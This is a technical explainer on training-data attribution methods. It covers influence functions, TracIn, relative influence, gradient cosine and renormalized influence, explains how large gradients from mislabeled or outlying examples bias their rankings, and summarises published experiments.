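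If the labeled class has probability $p$, the length of the error vector is between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$. An example with a higher $p$ can therefore have a longer error vector than one with a lower $p$ only when their values of $1-p$ differ by a factor of less than about 1.41. An example with $p = 0.999$ has a shorter error vector than one with $p = 0.01$, whatever the other probabilities are.

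### The low-loss penalty

Gradient-based scores multiply the training gradient by other quantities, so the gradient's error term also scales the score. As a result, they tend to rank badly fitted examples as highly influential and examples that the model predicts confidently as uninfluential. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the second effect the low-loss penalty. It applies to TracIn and to the influence function, where the inverse Hessian changes the direction and length of the gradient but leaves the error term as a multiplier.

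An example can have a low loss because it belongs to an influential group. Suppose a hundred nearly identical examples teach a model one fact. Each makes the others easy to predict, so all have small gradients and low scores. A low score roughly reflects an example's leave-one-out effect, because the other ninety-nine would still teach the fact, but removing the whole group could leave the model without it. Targeted attacks often rely on such groups, and in one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments the planted images had far lower losses than most of the clean images.

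Adding up individual scores does not fully solve the problem. According to the survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd, Koh and coauthors found in 2019 that the summed influence scores of a coherent group tend to underestimate the effect of removing it. The sums still ranked groups well, so the underestimate does not necessarily distort comparisons between similar groups.

Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients do have large effects on the model. But they object that influence estimates depend so heavily on gradient size that influential examples with smaller gradients go unnoticed.

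### Different kinds of outlier

The word "outlier" covers several kinds of example, and they don't all have large gradients for the same reason.

| Kind of example | Error term | Sensitivity term |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | Large until the model memorizes the label | Usually ordinary |
| Rare but correctly labeled | Large until the model learns the example | Often unusual in direction, sometimes large |
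| Ambiguous | Moderate, and may remain so | Usually ordinary |
| Unusually large input | Depends on how well the model predicts it | Large |

A mislabeled example can have the longest possible error vector. If a model is certain that a photograph shows a cat and the label is "dog", the error is nearly $-1$ on "dog" and $+1$ on "cat", so its length is about 1.41. The photograph may be ordinary, in which case correcting the label would make the gradient almost vanish.

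A rare example may have an equally large error because few other examples help the model predict it. Its input can also have high leverage, in which case the inverse Hessian can give it a high influence score even when its plain gradient norm is modest.

Ambiguous examples are less extreme. Suppose half the copies of one image have the label "4" and half have the label "9". The best prediction is 0.5 for each label, which leaves every copy with an error vector of length 0.71. More training cannot remove this error, because the inputs are identical. The gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions and cancel in the average, but an attribution ranking scores each copy separately, and each copy's gradient is still substantial.

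In a logistic regression without an intercept, a large input produces a long gradient mainly when the model gets the example wrong. Suppose the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the input by ten also multiplies the logit by ten, so the error falls from 0.1 to about $3\times10^{-10}$ and the gradient almost disappears despite the larger input. If the example had the opposite label, the error would rise from 0.9 to almost exactly 1, and the gradient would become about eleven times as long. The effect may be weaker in deep networks because they often rescale their internal features.

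*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* reports the best-known measurements of which examples have large gradients. Its GraNd score is an example's gradient norm at a given point in training, averaged over runs with different random starting parameters. Another score, EL2N, takes less compute to calculate because it uses only the average length of the error vector. The two scores agree if the gradients of the different class outputs are roughly at right angles and have similar lengths across classes and examples. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, EL2N became a good approximation of GraNd after a few epochs (passes through the training data), so by then the error term largely determined which examples had the longest gradients.

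At the start of training, differences in gradient norm don't show which examples are poorly fitted. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has an error vector of length 0.95 for every example, whatever the label, so the differences come from how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. An early version of "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reported that GraNd scores, which are expected gradient norms, already identified the examples worth keeping at initialization. Andreas Kirsch later traced this result to a software bug, and the corrected paper reports that GraNd scores at initialization perform poorly.

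High-scoring examples tended to be harder to learn, and the network forgot them more often during training. The very highest scorers included unrepresentative members of a class, objects at odd angles or on unusual backgrounds, and images with doubtful labels. To test whether high-scoring examples were useful, the researchers trained networks on 40% of CIFAR-10, chosen from different parts of the EL2N ranking. Accuracy improved as they chose higher-scoring examples, but it was highest when they left out roughly the top 500 images. When 10% of the labels were random, the best selection left out more. High-scoring examples therefore include both useful hard examples and harmful noise, which the score alone does not distinguish.

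A user would want to correct or remove a mislabeled example but may need to keep a rare one. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* cites a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that memorizing a training example can improve accuracy on new data if it is the only representative of its subgroup and the subgroup is common enough.

### Outliers that the network has memorized

Large networks can fit even wrong labels. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a cat labeled "chair". Feldman's theoretical paper also introduced the usual memorization score, which *APEX* (2026) restates. It measures how much the prediction for such an example depends on having trained on it:

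$$\operatorname{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

"Correct" here means matching the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. If the network always predicts "chair" when the image is in the training set and never does when the image is left out, the score is 1, the maximum. But once the network predicts "chair" with probability 0.999, the error term is only 0.001, the same as for an easy example with that probability. A gradient-based score from the final checkpoint may therefore rank the image low even though training on it changed the network.

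Earlier checkpoints can reveal the difference. Suppose a mislabeled example's label has probabilities 0.02, 0.30 and 0.999 at three checkpoints, while an ordinary example's label has probabilities 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999. The error, which is one minus the probability, is then 0.98, 0.70 and 0.001 for the mislabeled example and 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001 for the ordinary one. If everything else is equal, the two examples get the same score at the last checkpoint, but TracInCP, which adds up all three checkpoints, gives the mislabeled example a score about 15 times as high. For this reason, Hammoudeh and Lowd warn in their survey that highly influential examples can look uninfluential at the end of training, and that methods using several checkpoints may still find them.

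The high-leverage point in the linear regression is a simpler version of the same problem. It pulled the fit toward itself, so its residual was small even though its effect was large.

Gradient size is also not a reliable measure of memorization. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* found no correlation between memorization values and any of GraNd, EL2N or the number of times the network forgot each example, in a large image classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

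How much a memorized outlier falls in the ranking depends on how much the other gradients shrink. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99 and most correct labels 0.9999, the mislabeled example's error is tiny but still a hundred times as large as most others. *TAKE* (2026), which presents a method for condensing text datasets, assumes that noisy examples have large gradients until the model memorizes them and small ones afterward. Its proof also assumes that noisy examples tend to have smaller gradients than clean ones by the final checkpoint.

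Measurements after training can show the opposite. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) studied batch normalization, a common network component that rescales internal values using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. They flipped 1% or 5% of the labels in four image datasets and, on each, trained two convolutional networks that differed only in whether they used batch normalization. After training converged, they computed the gradient norm of every training example.

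In the networks with batch normalization, examples with flipped labels had clearly longer gradients than clean examples. In the networks without it, the flipped examples had shorter gradients that were harder to distinguish from those of clean examples. But in the paper's other experiments, batch normalization generally helped networks fit flipped labels, which should reduce the error term for those examples. Final gradients can therefore still help identify memorized outliers in some networks, and the error term probably doesn't fully explain why these outliers have large gradients.

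On CIFAR-10 with 5% of labels flipped, Doan and colleagues compared examples with similar losses, averaging both loss and gradient norm over training. In the network with batch normalization, outliers had larger gradients than other examples. Similar losses mean roughly similar error terms, so most of the difference must come from the sensitivity term, which is how strongly the outputs depend on the parameters.

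Their theoretical explanation concerns batch-normalization layers. Each one divides its input by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiplies the result by a learned scale $\gamma$, which multiplies the sensitivity term by about $\gamma/\sigma$. Outliers that the network has not yet fitted push $\gamma$ up, while typical examples largely determine $\sigma$. In a batch of 256, for instance, a value five standard deviations from the mean accounts for only about 10% of the variance. In a small network trained with 10% noisy data, $\gamma/\sigma$ was well above 1 in every batch-normalization layer.

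The size of this ratio is partly arbitrary, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge, because multiplying the preceding weights by a constant changes $\sigma$ without changing the network's predictions. This rescaling also changes the gradient norm, so comparing norms between the two kinds of network is risky. Comparing clean and flipped examples within one network avoids the problem.

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measured the effective rank of last-layer gradients, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over, instead of their lengths. The effective rank rose sharply as training moved from learning general patterns to memorizing noisy labels, and removing a corrupted example usually reduced it more than removing a clean one. The paper also derives conditions under which this signal weakens after memorization. Under those conditions, even a method based on the spread of gradient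 directions would work better with a checkpoint from before the network finishes memorizing.

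## Relative influence, which limits the effect on the whole model

The influence function scores every training example for the same small change in weight. If that change shifts the parameters ten times as far for an outlier as for an ordinary example, the larger shift counts in full toward the outlier's score. Relative influence (RelatIF), which Barshan and colleagues proposed, instead applies the same small limit to how much each example may change the model as a whole. It finds the training example that, when given more or less weight, can change the loss on a test input the most within that limit.

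Relative influence limits a training example's effect on the whole model, which can be measured by how far the parameters move (parameter-relative influence) or by how much the model's losses change (loss-relative influence).

### Limiting the change in the parameters

Giving an example extra weight $\epsilon$ shifts the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the example's gradient. To first order, the loss on a test input with gradient $g'$ then changes by $-\epsilon I$, where $I = g'^\top H^{-1}g$ is the ordinary influence. Suppose the parameters may move a distance of at most $\delta$. Then

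$$|\epsilon|\,\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |\epsilon| \le \frac{\delta}{\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert}.$$

An outlier reaches the limit after a small change in weight, while an ordinary example can take a much larger one. The change in test loss is proportional to $\epsilon$, so it is largest at the limit, where it equals $\delta\,|I|/\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert$. The budget $\delta$ is the same for every example, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged. Keeping the sign of $I$, to tell proponents from opponents, gives the parameter-relative score:

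$$\frac{g'^\top H^{-1}g}{\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert} = \lVert g'\rVert\cos(g',\,H^{-1}g).$$

The relative influence score is the ordinary cosine between the test gradient and the parameter shift that removing the training example would cause, multiplied by the norm of the test gradient, which is the same for all training examples. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, the shift has the same direction as the training example's gradient, so the score ranks examples in the same order as gradient cosine.

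*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a score based instead on a parameter step that lowers the loss on the training example itself by a fixed amount. An example with a smaller gradient needs a longer step to do this, and the resulting effect on the test loss is proportional to $g'\cdot g/\lVert g\rVert^2$. If two training examples have the same cosine, the one with half the gradient norm gets twice the score, so the bias now favors small gradients. The paper's own method uses the cosine.

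### Limiting the change in the losses

Distance in parameter space is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, because some parameters can move a long way with little effect on the predictions, while a small change in others affects almost every prediction. Loss-relative influence therefore limits the expected squared change in loss instead. The expectation is over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities.

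Let $g_j$ be the gradient of one of these examples. The Fisher information matrix $F$ is the average of $g_jg_j^\top$ over them, and in this derivation it takes the place of the Hessian. Reweighting a training example with gradient $g$ changes the loss on example $j$ by $-\epsilon\,g_j^\top F^{-1}g$. Squaring this and taking the average gives

$$\epsilon^2\,g^\top F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_jg_j^\top\big]\,F^{-1}g = \epsilon^2\,g^\top F^{-1}g.$$

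The expectation in the middle is $F$, so it cancels one of the two inverses. What remains is $\epsilon^2$ times the example's self-influence. If this may not exceed $\delta^2$, then $|\epsilon|$ may not exceed $\delta$ divided by the square root of self-influence, and the loss-relative score is

$$\frac{g'^\top F^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}}.$$

This is a cosine under the inner product $\langle a,b\rangle = a^\top F^{-1}b$, up to a factor that depends only on the test input. The cosine equals the ordinary cosine between the two gradients after both are multiplied by $F^{-1/2}$. If $F$ is the identity matrix, the ranking again matches that of gradient cosine.

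$F$ and $H$ approximately agree when the model's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones. Barshan and colleagues found that the method returned similar examples in practice with either matrix. They also showed that limiting the expected squared change in loss is equivalent to limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the reweighting. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

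Parameter-relative and loss-relative influence can rank training examples differently when the curvature differs between directions. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 1 along the first and 4 along the second, and the test gradient is (1, 1.5). Training example P has gradient (1, 0) and Q has gradient (0, 4), so multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives parameter shifts of (1, 0) for P and (0, 1) for Q. Both shifts have length 1, so parameter-relative influence is 1 for P and 1.5 for Q, which ranks Q first. Loss-relative influence divides by the square root of self-influence instead. Self-influence is 1 for P and 4 for Q, because a shift of the same length changes the model's losses more along the direction with higher curvature. Loss-relative influence is therefore 1 for P and 1.5/2 = 0.75 for Q, which ranks P first.

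Loss-relative influence has another advantage: it doesn't depend on the units of the parameters. Expressing one parameter in units a thousand times smaller changes its gradient and the Fisher matrix in ways that cancel exactly, but it also changes distances in parameter space, so it can change a parameter-relative ranking. The damping constant that practical methods add to the diagonal partly reduces this advantage, because its size relative to the curvature depends on the units. In Barshan and colleagues' experiments, the loss-relative and parameter-relative versions returned visually similar images and almost equally varied lists.

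### What happens to the error term

Poorly fitted examples have large gradients mainly because of their error term, and relative influence removes its size. In a model with a single output, the gradient is $g = e\,\phi$, where $e$ is the error and $\phi$ is the sensitivity of the output to the parameters. The loss-relative score becomes

$$\frac{e\;g'^\top F^{-1}\phi}{|e|\,\sqrt{\phi^\top F^{-1}\phi}},$$

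so only the sign of $e$ remains. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* gives this cancellation as the reason why relative influence returns fewer outliers and mislabeled examples, and describes the score as independent of the training label. Strictly, the label still determines the sign. If a cat-or-dog classifier's training set contains a cat labeled "dog", correcting the label while keeping the parameters fixed would leave the score equally far from zero but on the other side. With several outputs the error is a vector. Its length cancels but its direction does not, so the label has more effect on the score.

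The cancellation also removes the low-loss penalty in this setting, so an example that the model predicts with probability 0.999 can score as high as one it gets wrong if their sensitivity terms are equally well aligned with the test gradient.

Relative influence also removes the size of the sensitivity term. Barshan and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary depends only on training points that are misclassified or close to the boundary, so all other points have zero influence. The error term has the same size for each of the remaining points, so ordinary influence ranks them by their inner product with the test point in the model's feature space. Relative influence divides that inner product by the norm of the training point, so large inputs no longer have an advantage.

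### Removing the top example and retraining

To compare the scores with real effects, Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST and picked 100 test images at random. For each image, they removed the training example that a method ranked most helpful, retrained the model with the same random seed, and measured the changes in the test image's loss, the parameters, and the losses across the training set. They also tried removing the test image's nearest neighbor. The table gives means and standard errors.

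| Ranking method | Change in test loss | Distance moved by parameters | Root of summed squared changes in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| Parameter-relative influence | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| Loss-relative influence | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

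Removing the top example by relative influence moved the parameters about a tenth as far as removing the top example by ordinary influence, and its effect on the training losses was 11 to 13 times smaller. But its average effect on the test image was about four-fifths as large.

The differences in test loss are much less certain. The gap between the influence function and relative influence is about 0.002, and the standard errors overlap. All the methods used the same 100 images, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. The effects also vary widely between images. With 100 images, a standard error of 0.0027 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.027, more than three times the mean, so a few images may account for much of the average. The average effect is small for every method. A rise of 0.0106 in the loss would lower a probability of 0.90 to about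 0.89.

Barshan and colleagues also divided the change in each test image's loss by the distance the parameters moved. This ratio averaged 0.475 for loss-relative influence, 0.459 for parameter-relative influence, 0.311 for the influence function and 0.304 for nearest neighbors. Relative influence is designed to pick examples with high ratios of this kind, so a higher average would show that its approximations work, not that the ratio is the right thing to maximize. The standard errors, between about 0.17 and 0.23, are too large to establish even that the approximations work.

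The nearest-neighbor row suggests that relative influence does more than find lookalikes. Removing its top example changed the test loss by nearly twice as much on average as removing the nearest neighbor, although the uncertainty is again large. Most of the examples it chose were not nearest neighbors. As the lists grew from one example to 20, the overlap with the nearest neighbors rose on MNIST and fell on CIFAR-10.

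Some overlap is expected in a logistic regression, because each gradient is the product of an error vector and the input. If the identity replaces the Hessian, the cosine between two gradients equals the cosine between their error vectors times the cosine between their images. The convolutional network's gradients are not tied to the pixels this directly. In examples that Barshan and colleagues selected from CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbors had similar pixels to the test image but showed different things, while relative influence returned images of the right class.

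### From logistic regression to language models

Logistic regression is a good place to check the derivation. With a small amount of regularization, its loss is strictly convex, so retraining reaches the same minimum every time and the effect of removing one example is measurable. But success there does not show that relative influence predicts leave-one-out effects in deep networks, which do not meet these conditions. Barshan and colleagues did not repeat the retraining experiment on their convolutional network or their surname classifier. They also had no control that selected examples by gradient norm alone, so it is unclear how much of the influence function's larger effect on test loss would come from removing any training example with a large gradient.

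A more recent experiment tested relative influence on larger models by removing many examples at once. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that teach a language model a grammatical construction without containing it. They trained five models with about 67 million parameters each on English Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. For example, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself".

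For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by loss-relative influence, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. They excluded sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest (about 2.5% of the training set), and retrained from the same starting parameters. They then measured accuracy on sentence pairs not used in the ranking. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences matched for length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points.

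They also measured how much each removal affected the other phenomena. Removing a phenomenon's own top sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's top sentences. If the same globally influential sentences had filled every list, each removal would have hurt accuracy on all the phenomena. As one would expect, related phenomena did share some influential sentences. The average loss was 2.2 points between phenomena in the same grammatical category and 0.4 points between those in different categories.

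Dai and colleagues did not run the same test with unnormalized influence, so the experiment does not show how much of this specificity comes from the denominator. Each ranking also combined hundreds of sentence pairs, which is an easier target than a single test input. Dai and colleagues do not interpret the individual scores as leave-one-out predictions.

### Computing the denominator

Ordinary influence needs only one inverse-Hessian product per test input, $H^{-1}g'$, which is used in a dot product with every training gradient. Relative influence also has a denominator that depends on the training example, so it needs a separate inverse-Hessian product for each one, or 60,000 for MNIST. But the denominators do not depend on the test input, so one can compute them once and store one number per training example.

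Barshan and colleagues made this affordable with approximations modeled on K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with a matrix $A$, the average product of the layer's inputs with themselves, and a matrix $B$, the same for the loss gradients at the layer's outputs. Together these have two million entries. If an example passes through the layer once, with input $x$ and output gradient $d$, its self-influence in that layer (without damping) is

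$$\big(x^\top A^{-1}x\big)\,\big(d^\top B^{-1}d\big).$$

The first factor is proportional to the leverage of the layer's input, and the second is large when the error signal at the output is unusually strong. The denominator therefore grows for the same two reasons that an example's influence grows in linear regression.

Barshan and colleagues used these approximations only for the denominator and a more general iterative method for the numerator. When the two parts use different approximations, the score is only roughly a cosine.

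Low-rank projection further reduces the computation and memory needed. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, introduced LoGra, which compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. They estimate that for a model with 8 billion parameters the projection matrices take about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for an ordinary projection of the same size. In their largest runs, they compressed each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers. At that size, one can store a gradient for every training example and invert the curvature matrix directly, so self-influence takes little compute.

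The storage takes up 3.5 TB for a billion tokens of text, but it avoids recomputing the training gradients for every new batch of test inputs. On one GPU, LoGra scored about 79,000 pairs of training and test examples per second for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with 12 for EK-FAC.

Choe and colleagues switched to loss-relative influence for these runs because the ordinary influence function often ranked outliers with large gradients as the most valuable data. Their code computes loss-relative influence with a setting called "cosine". Many of the results look sensible. For a Llama 3 response about improving data privacy, the top passage described how a US intelligence agency evaluates its privacy protections. For a text about a dream-manipulation product, the top passage was an article about inducing lucid dreams.

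Some results were clear failures. For a tweet about environmental degradation, the top passage concerned a safe-driving competition in Seattle. When Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, answered a prompt about US healthcare and ended with a nonsensical web address, two of the top three results consisted largely of web addresses. Choe and colleagues suspect that the address dominated the test gradient, a problem that dividing by a measure of the training gradient's size cannot correct.

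They judged these results by resemblance and did not retrain the large models. They did retrain three much smaller models, to test the accuracy of the projection. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC in those tests and clearly better than the other methods, but this is not evidence for relative influence in particular.

The closely related TrackStar method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* projects each gradient, corrects it for curvature and scales it to unit length, so the dot product of two stored vectors is already a cosine. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian. It samples many parameter settings near the trained ones and measures the covariance between the losses on a training example and a test input. A few examples with highly variable losses can dominate this covariance, so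 the paper also uses the correlation. If the sampled parameters vary most along the flat directions, with a covariance proportional to $H^{-1}$, the correlation is approximately the cosine underlying loss-relative influence.

Damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal, affects what all the Hessian-based versions measure. Directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ all count as about equally flat. If $\lambda$ is much larger than all the curvatures, the damped matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity, and relative influence ranks examples like gradient cosine. Two studies that report relative influence may therefore use rather different scores.

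### Explaining predictions and debugging datasets

Barshan and colleagues do not regard relative influence as better for every purpose. They illustrate its use in checking an uncertain prediction. A network classified an image as a bird but also gave "plane" a high probability. They used relative influence to find the most relevant training images for each label, and comparing these with the test image suggested that the test image showed a plane. The same comparison could show a developer what kind of training images to collect.

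Barshan and colleagues think a data scientist who suspects a dataset contains bad examples may well want both rankings. The denominators of loss-relative influence can also help, because sorting by them is the same as sorting by self-influence, which tends to put mislabeled examples near the top. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), high self-influence can also point to errors in an example's features. Barshan and colleagues did not test either ranking on users, and suggest that a large user study could clarify the strengths and weaknesses of relative influence.

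## Renormalized influence and gradient cosine similarity

Relative influence divides each score by a measure of the training example's effect on the whole model, which requires estimating the curvature. Dividing by the length of the example's gradient is simpler. This gives gradient cosine when the score is the dot product at a single checkpoint, and what Hammoudeh and Lowd call renormalized influence for other scores.

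### Similarity between inputs

Gradient cosine began as a way to measure how similar two inputs are to a network, not as a correction for outliers. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, first presented in 2019, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain why a network had learned to align satellite images with building maps from badly aligned training data. The median error fell from 18 pixels in the original data to 3.5 after three rounds of training the network and realigning the data with it. They explained this by proposing that the network averages out label errors across similar inputs. To count those inputs, they needed to define similarity using the network instead of the pixels.

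Suppose the network has a single output $f(x)$, and someone wants to raise it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The shortest parameter step that does this, to first order, is $\varepsilon\nabla f(x)/\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$. The same step changes the output on another input $x'$ by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

If the fraction is close to 1, changing the output on $x$ changes the output on $x'$ by about the same amount. But the fraction depends on which input comes first. If the two gradients have norms 1 and 10 and a cosine of 0.5, the fraction is 5 when $x$ has the smaller gradient and 0.05 when it has the larger one. Charpiat and colleagues therefore also considered two symmetric measures, the dot product and the cosine, and noted that the cosine has the advantage of staying between −1 and 1. They proved that if the cosine is exactly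 1, a network with one output and a standard last layer gives both inputs the same output.

These are gradients of the output rather than the loss. Charpiat and colleagues avoided the loss because it would make similarity depend on the training criterion, and because with noisy labels the errors that remain after training point in random directions. A loss gradient is an error term times a sensitivity term, and they kept only the sensitivity term. A badly fitted example therefore has no automatic advantage, even in their dot product.

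Later work on attribution usually takes the cosine between loss gradients, whereas the original measure used output gradients. For a model with one output, each error term is a single number, so the only difference is that the sign flips when the two examples' errors have opposite signs. With several outputs, the errors also determine how the gradients of the different outputs combine, so the labels have more effect on the cosine.

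### Three tests for explanations by example

The best-known evidence for gradient cosine comes from Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, who compared it with 13 other scores. They wanted to explain a prediction to a user by showing a similar training example: the model classified this image as a cat because a similar training image was a cat. They used three tests:

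- The model randomization test, which Adebayo and coauthors proposed in 2018, compares the rankings from a trained model and a randomly initialized one. If the rankings are strongly correlated, the score barely depends on what the model has learned.
- The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the label that the model predicts for the test input.
- The identical subclass test randomly divides the original classes into two groups and trains a model to tell the groups apart. The top-ranked example must belong to the test input's original class. If cats and trucks are in the same group, for example, a cat should bring up another cat. This test uses only correctly classified inputs.

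Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on logistic regressions and neural networks, using six image, text and tabular datasets. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. The table shows average success rates for some of the scores.

| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
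| Relative influence (losses) | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |

All of these passed the randomization test except the cosine of raw inputs, which doesn't use the model. Gradient cosine had a success rate of at least 0.97 on the identical class test for every dataset and model. The dot product scored 0.87 or more on five of the six logistic regressions, but ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 on neural networks. The gap widened when all top ten examples had to have the predicted label. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the dot product met this stricter requirement for 15% of test inputs and gradient cosine for 92%.

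Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to large gradient norms. In the CIFAR-10 network, very few training examples had gradients with extremely large norms, but the dot product and the influence function selected almost only those examples, often the same images for test inputs of different classes. The angle between the gradients seemed to have almost no effect on which examples were selected.

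One example is a news headline about John Kerry widening his lead in a California poll. The influence function returned a sports story about the death of a Greek judoka, and the dot product returned a story about a trial. Gradient cosine returned a headline about another poll, in which Bush led Kerry by two points.

Large gradient norms do not explain every failure. On the CIFAR-10 network, the influence function had a success rate of 0.10 on the identical class test, which is chance level for ten classes, and relative influence reached only 0.12. When Hanawa and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, normalization raised the rate from 0.20 to 0.93. Inaccurate inverse-Hessian products are therefore a more likely cause of the influence function's failure here than large gradient norms.

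They also tried ranking training examples by how close their gradients $g$ are to the test gradient $g'$. The negative squared distance is

$$-\lVert g'-g\rVert^2 = 2\,g'\cdot g-\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert g'\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every training example, and the middle term penalizes long gradients. For a given cosine, the highest-scoring training gradient has length $\lVert g'\rVert\cos(g',g)$, so it is never longer than the test gradient. This score had a success rate of at least 0.90 on the identical class test in every setting, but it did worse than the cosine on most of the subclass tests.

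### Whether same-class retrieval measures influence

A preference for examples of the same class is partly built into loss gradients. In a classifier, the error vector has a negative entry for the labeled class and positive entries for the others. The error vectors of two examples with the same label therefore never have a negative cosine, while those of examples with different labels often do. For example, a test input's error vector (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.15 with (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1), from a training example of the same class, and −0.09 with (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), from a training example of a different class.

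With only two classes, any two error vectors point in exactly the same or opposite directions. If the model is a logistic regression with non-negative inputs, such as pixel brightness, no example from the other class can have a positive score. Both the dot product and gradient cosine then pass the identical class test even if the model's weights are random. A weaker version of this effect may explain why the dot product did so well on logistic regressions with more classes.

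A method could also pass the identical class test every time without measuring influence, by returning a random training example with the predicted label. But an influential example can fail the test. Suppose the model gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "horse", and mistakes a training image of a deer for a horse. Correcting that mistake lowers the probability of "horse", which can improve the prediction for the cat. If a method ranked the deer first for this reason, the test would count it as a failure.

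The subclass test is harder to pass using labels alone. Hanawa and colleagues found that the cosine between error vectors, without the rest of the gradient, did about as well as chance. But a method can still score well by measuring how similar the inputs are. The cosine of raw inputs, which uses no information about the model, averaged 0.62, well above the dot product's 0.40.

Hanawa and colleagues describe all three tests as minimal requirements. They designed both class tests to check plausibility, meaning whether an explanation would convince a user, and only the randomization test concerns faithfulness to the model. Their results are good evidence that large norms make dot-product rankings poor explanations by example. But they did not retrain models to measure influence, so the results do not show which score better predicts the effect of removing an example. Bacha and George relied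 on these results when they chose gradient cosine for their method, which highlights the influential parts of training images. They also chose gradient cosine because it takes less computation than the influence function.

### Renormalizing other scores

Hammoudeh and Lowd had a different purpose: finding malicious examples that an attacker has added to the training set. They define renormalized influence as any influence score in which each gradient $g$ is replaced by the unit vector $g/\lVert g\rVert$. For the influence function, this gives

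$$\frac{1}{n}\,g'^{\top}H^{-1}\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

They leave out the test norm because it does not change the ranking.

They also renormalized representer points, a method that Yeh and coauthors introduced in 2018. It uses only the last layer of a network and assumes that this layer has reached the minimum of its loss, including a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. The layer's weights are then a weighted sum of the training examples' features, so its output on a test input is a sum of contributions from the training examples. Example $i$ contributes

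$$-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a_{y_i}}\;f_i\cdot f',$$

where $f_i$ and $f'$ are the features of the training and test inputs, and the derivative is the error on the training example's labeled class. Renormalization replaces this derivative with its sign. The lengths of the feature vectors remain, so an example with unusually large features keeps its advantage.

For TracIn and TracInCP, renormalization divides by both the training norm and the test norm at every step or checkpoint. Renormalized TracInCP is called GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity. Leaving out the constant batch size, it is

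$$\text{GAS}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\cos(g'_i,g_i).$$

The algorithm is short:

1. During training, save the parameters and learning rate at $k$ checkpoints.
2. Set every training example's score to zero.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the test input's gradient, using the label that the final model predicts, and divide it by its norm.
4. Compute each training example's gradient at the same checkpoint and divide it by its norm. Take the dot product with the scaled test gradient, multiply by the learning rate, and add the result to the example's score.

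TracInCP follows the same steps without the two divisions, so the methods take almost the same time. On one older GPU, scoring a two-class CIFAR-10 training set took about 2.6 hours for one test input. When 16 test inputs shared the same training gradients, scoring took about 25 minutes per test input.

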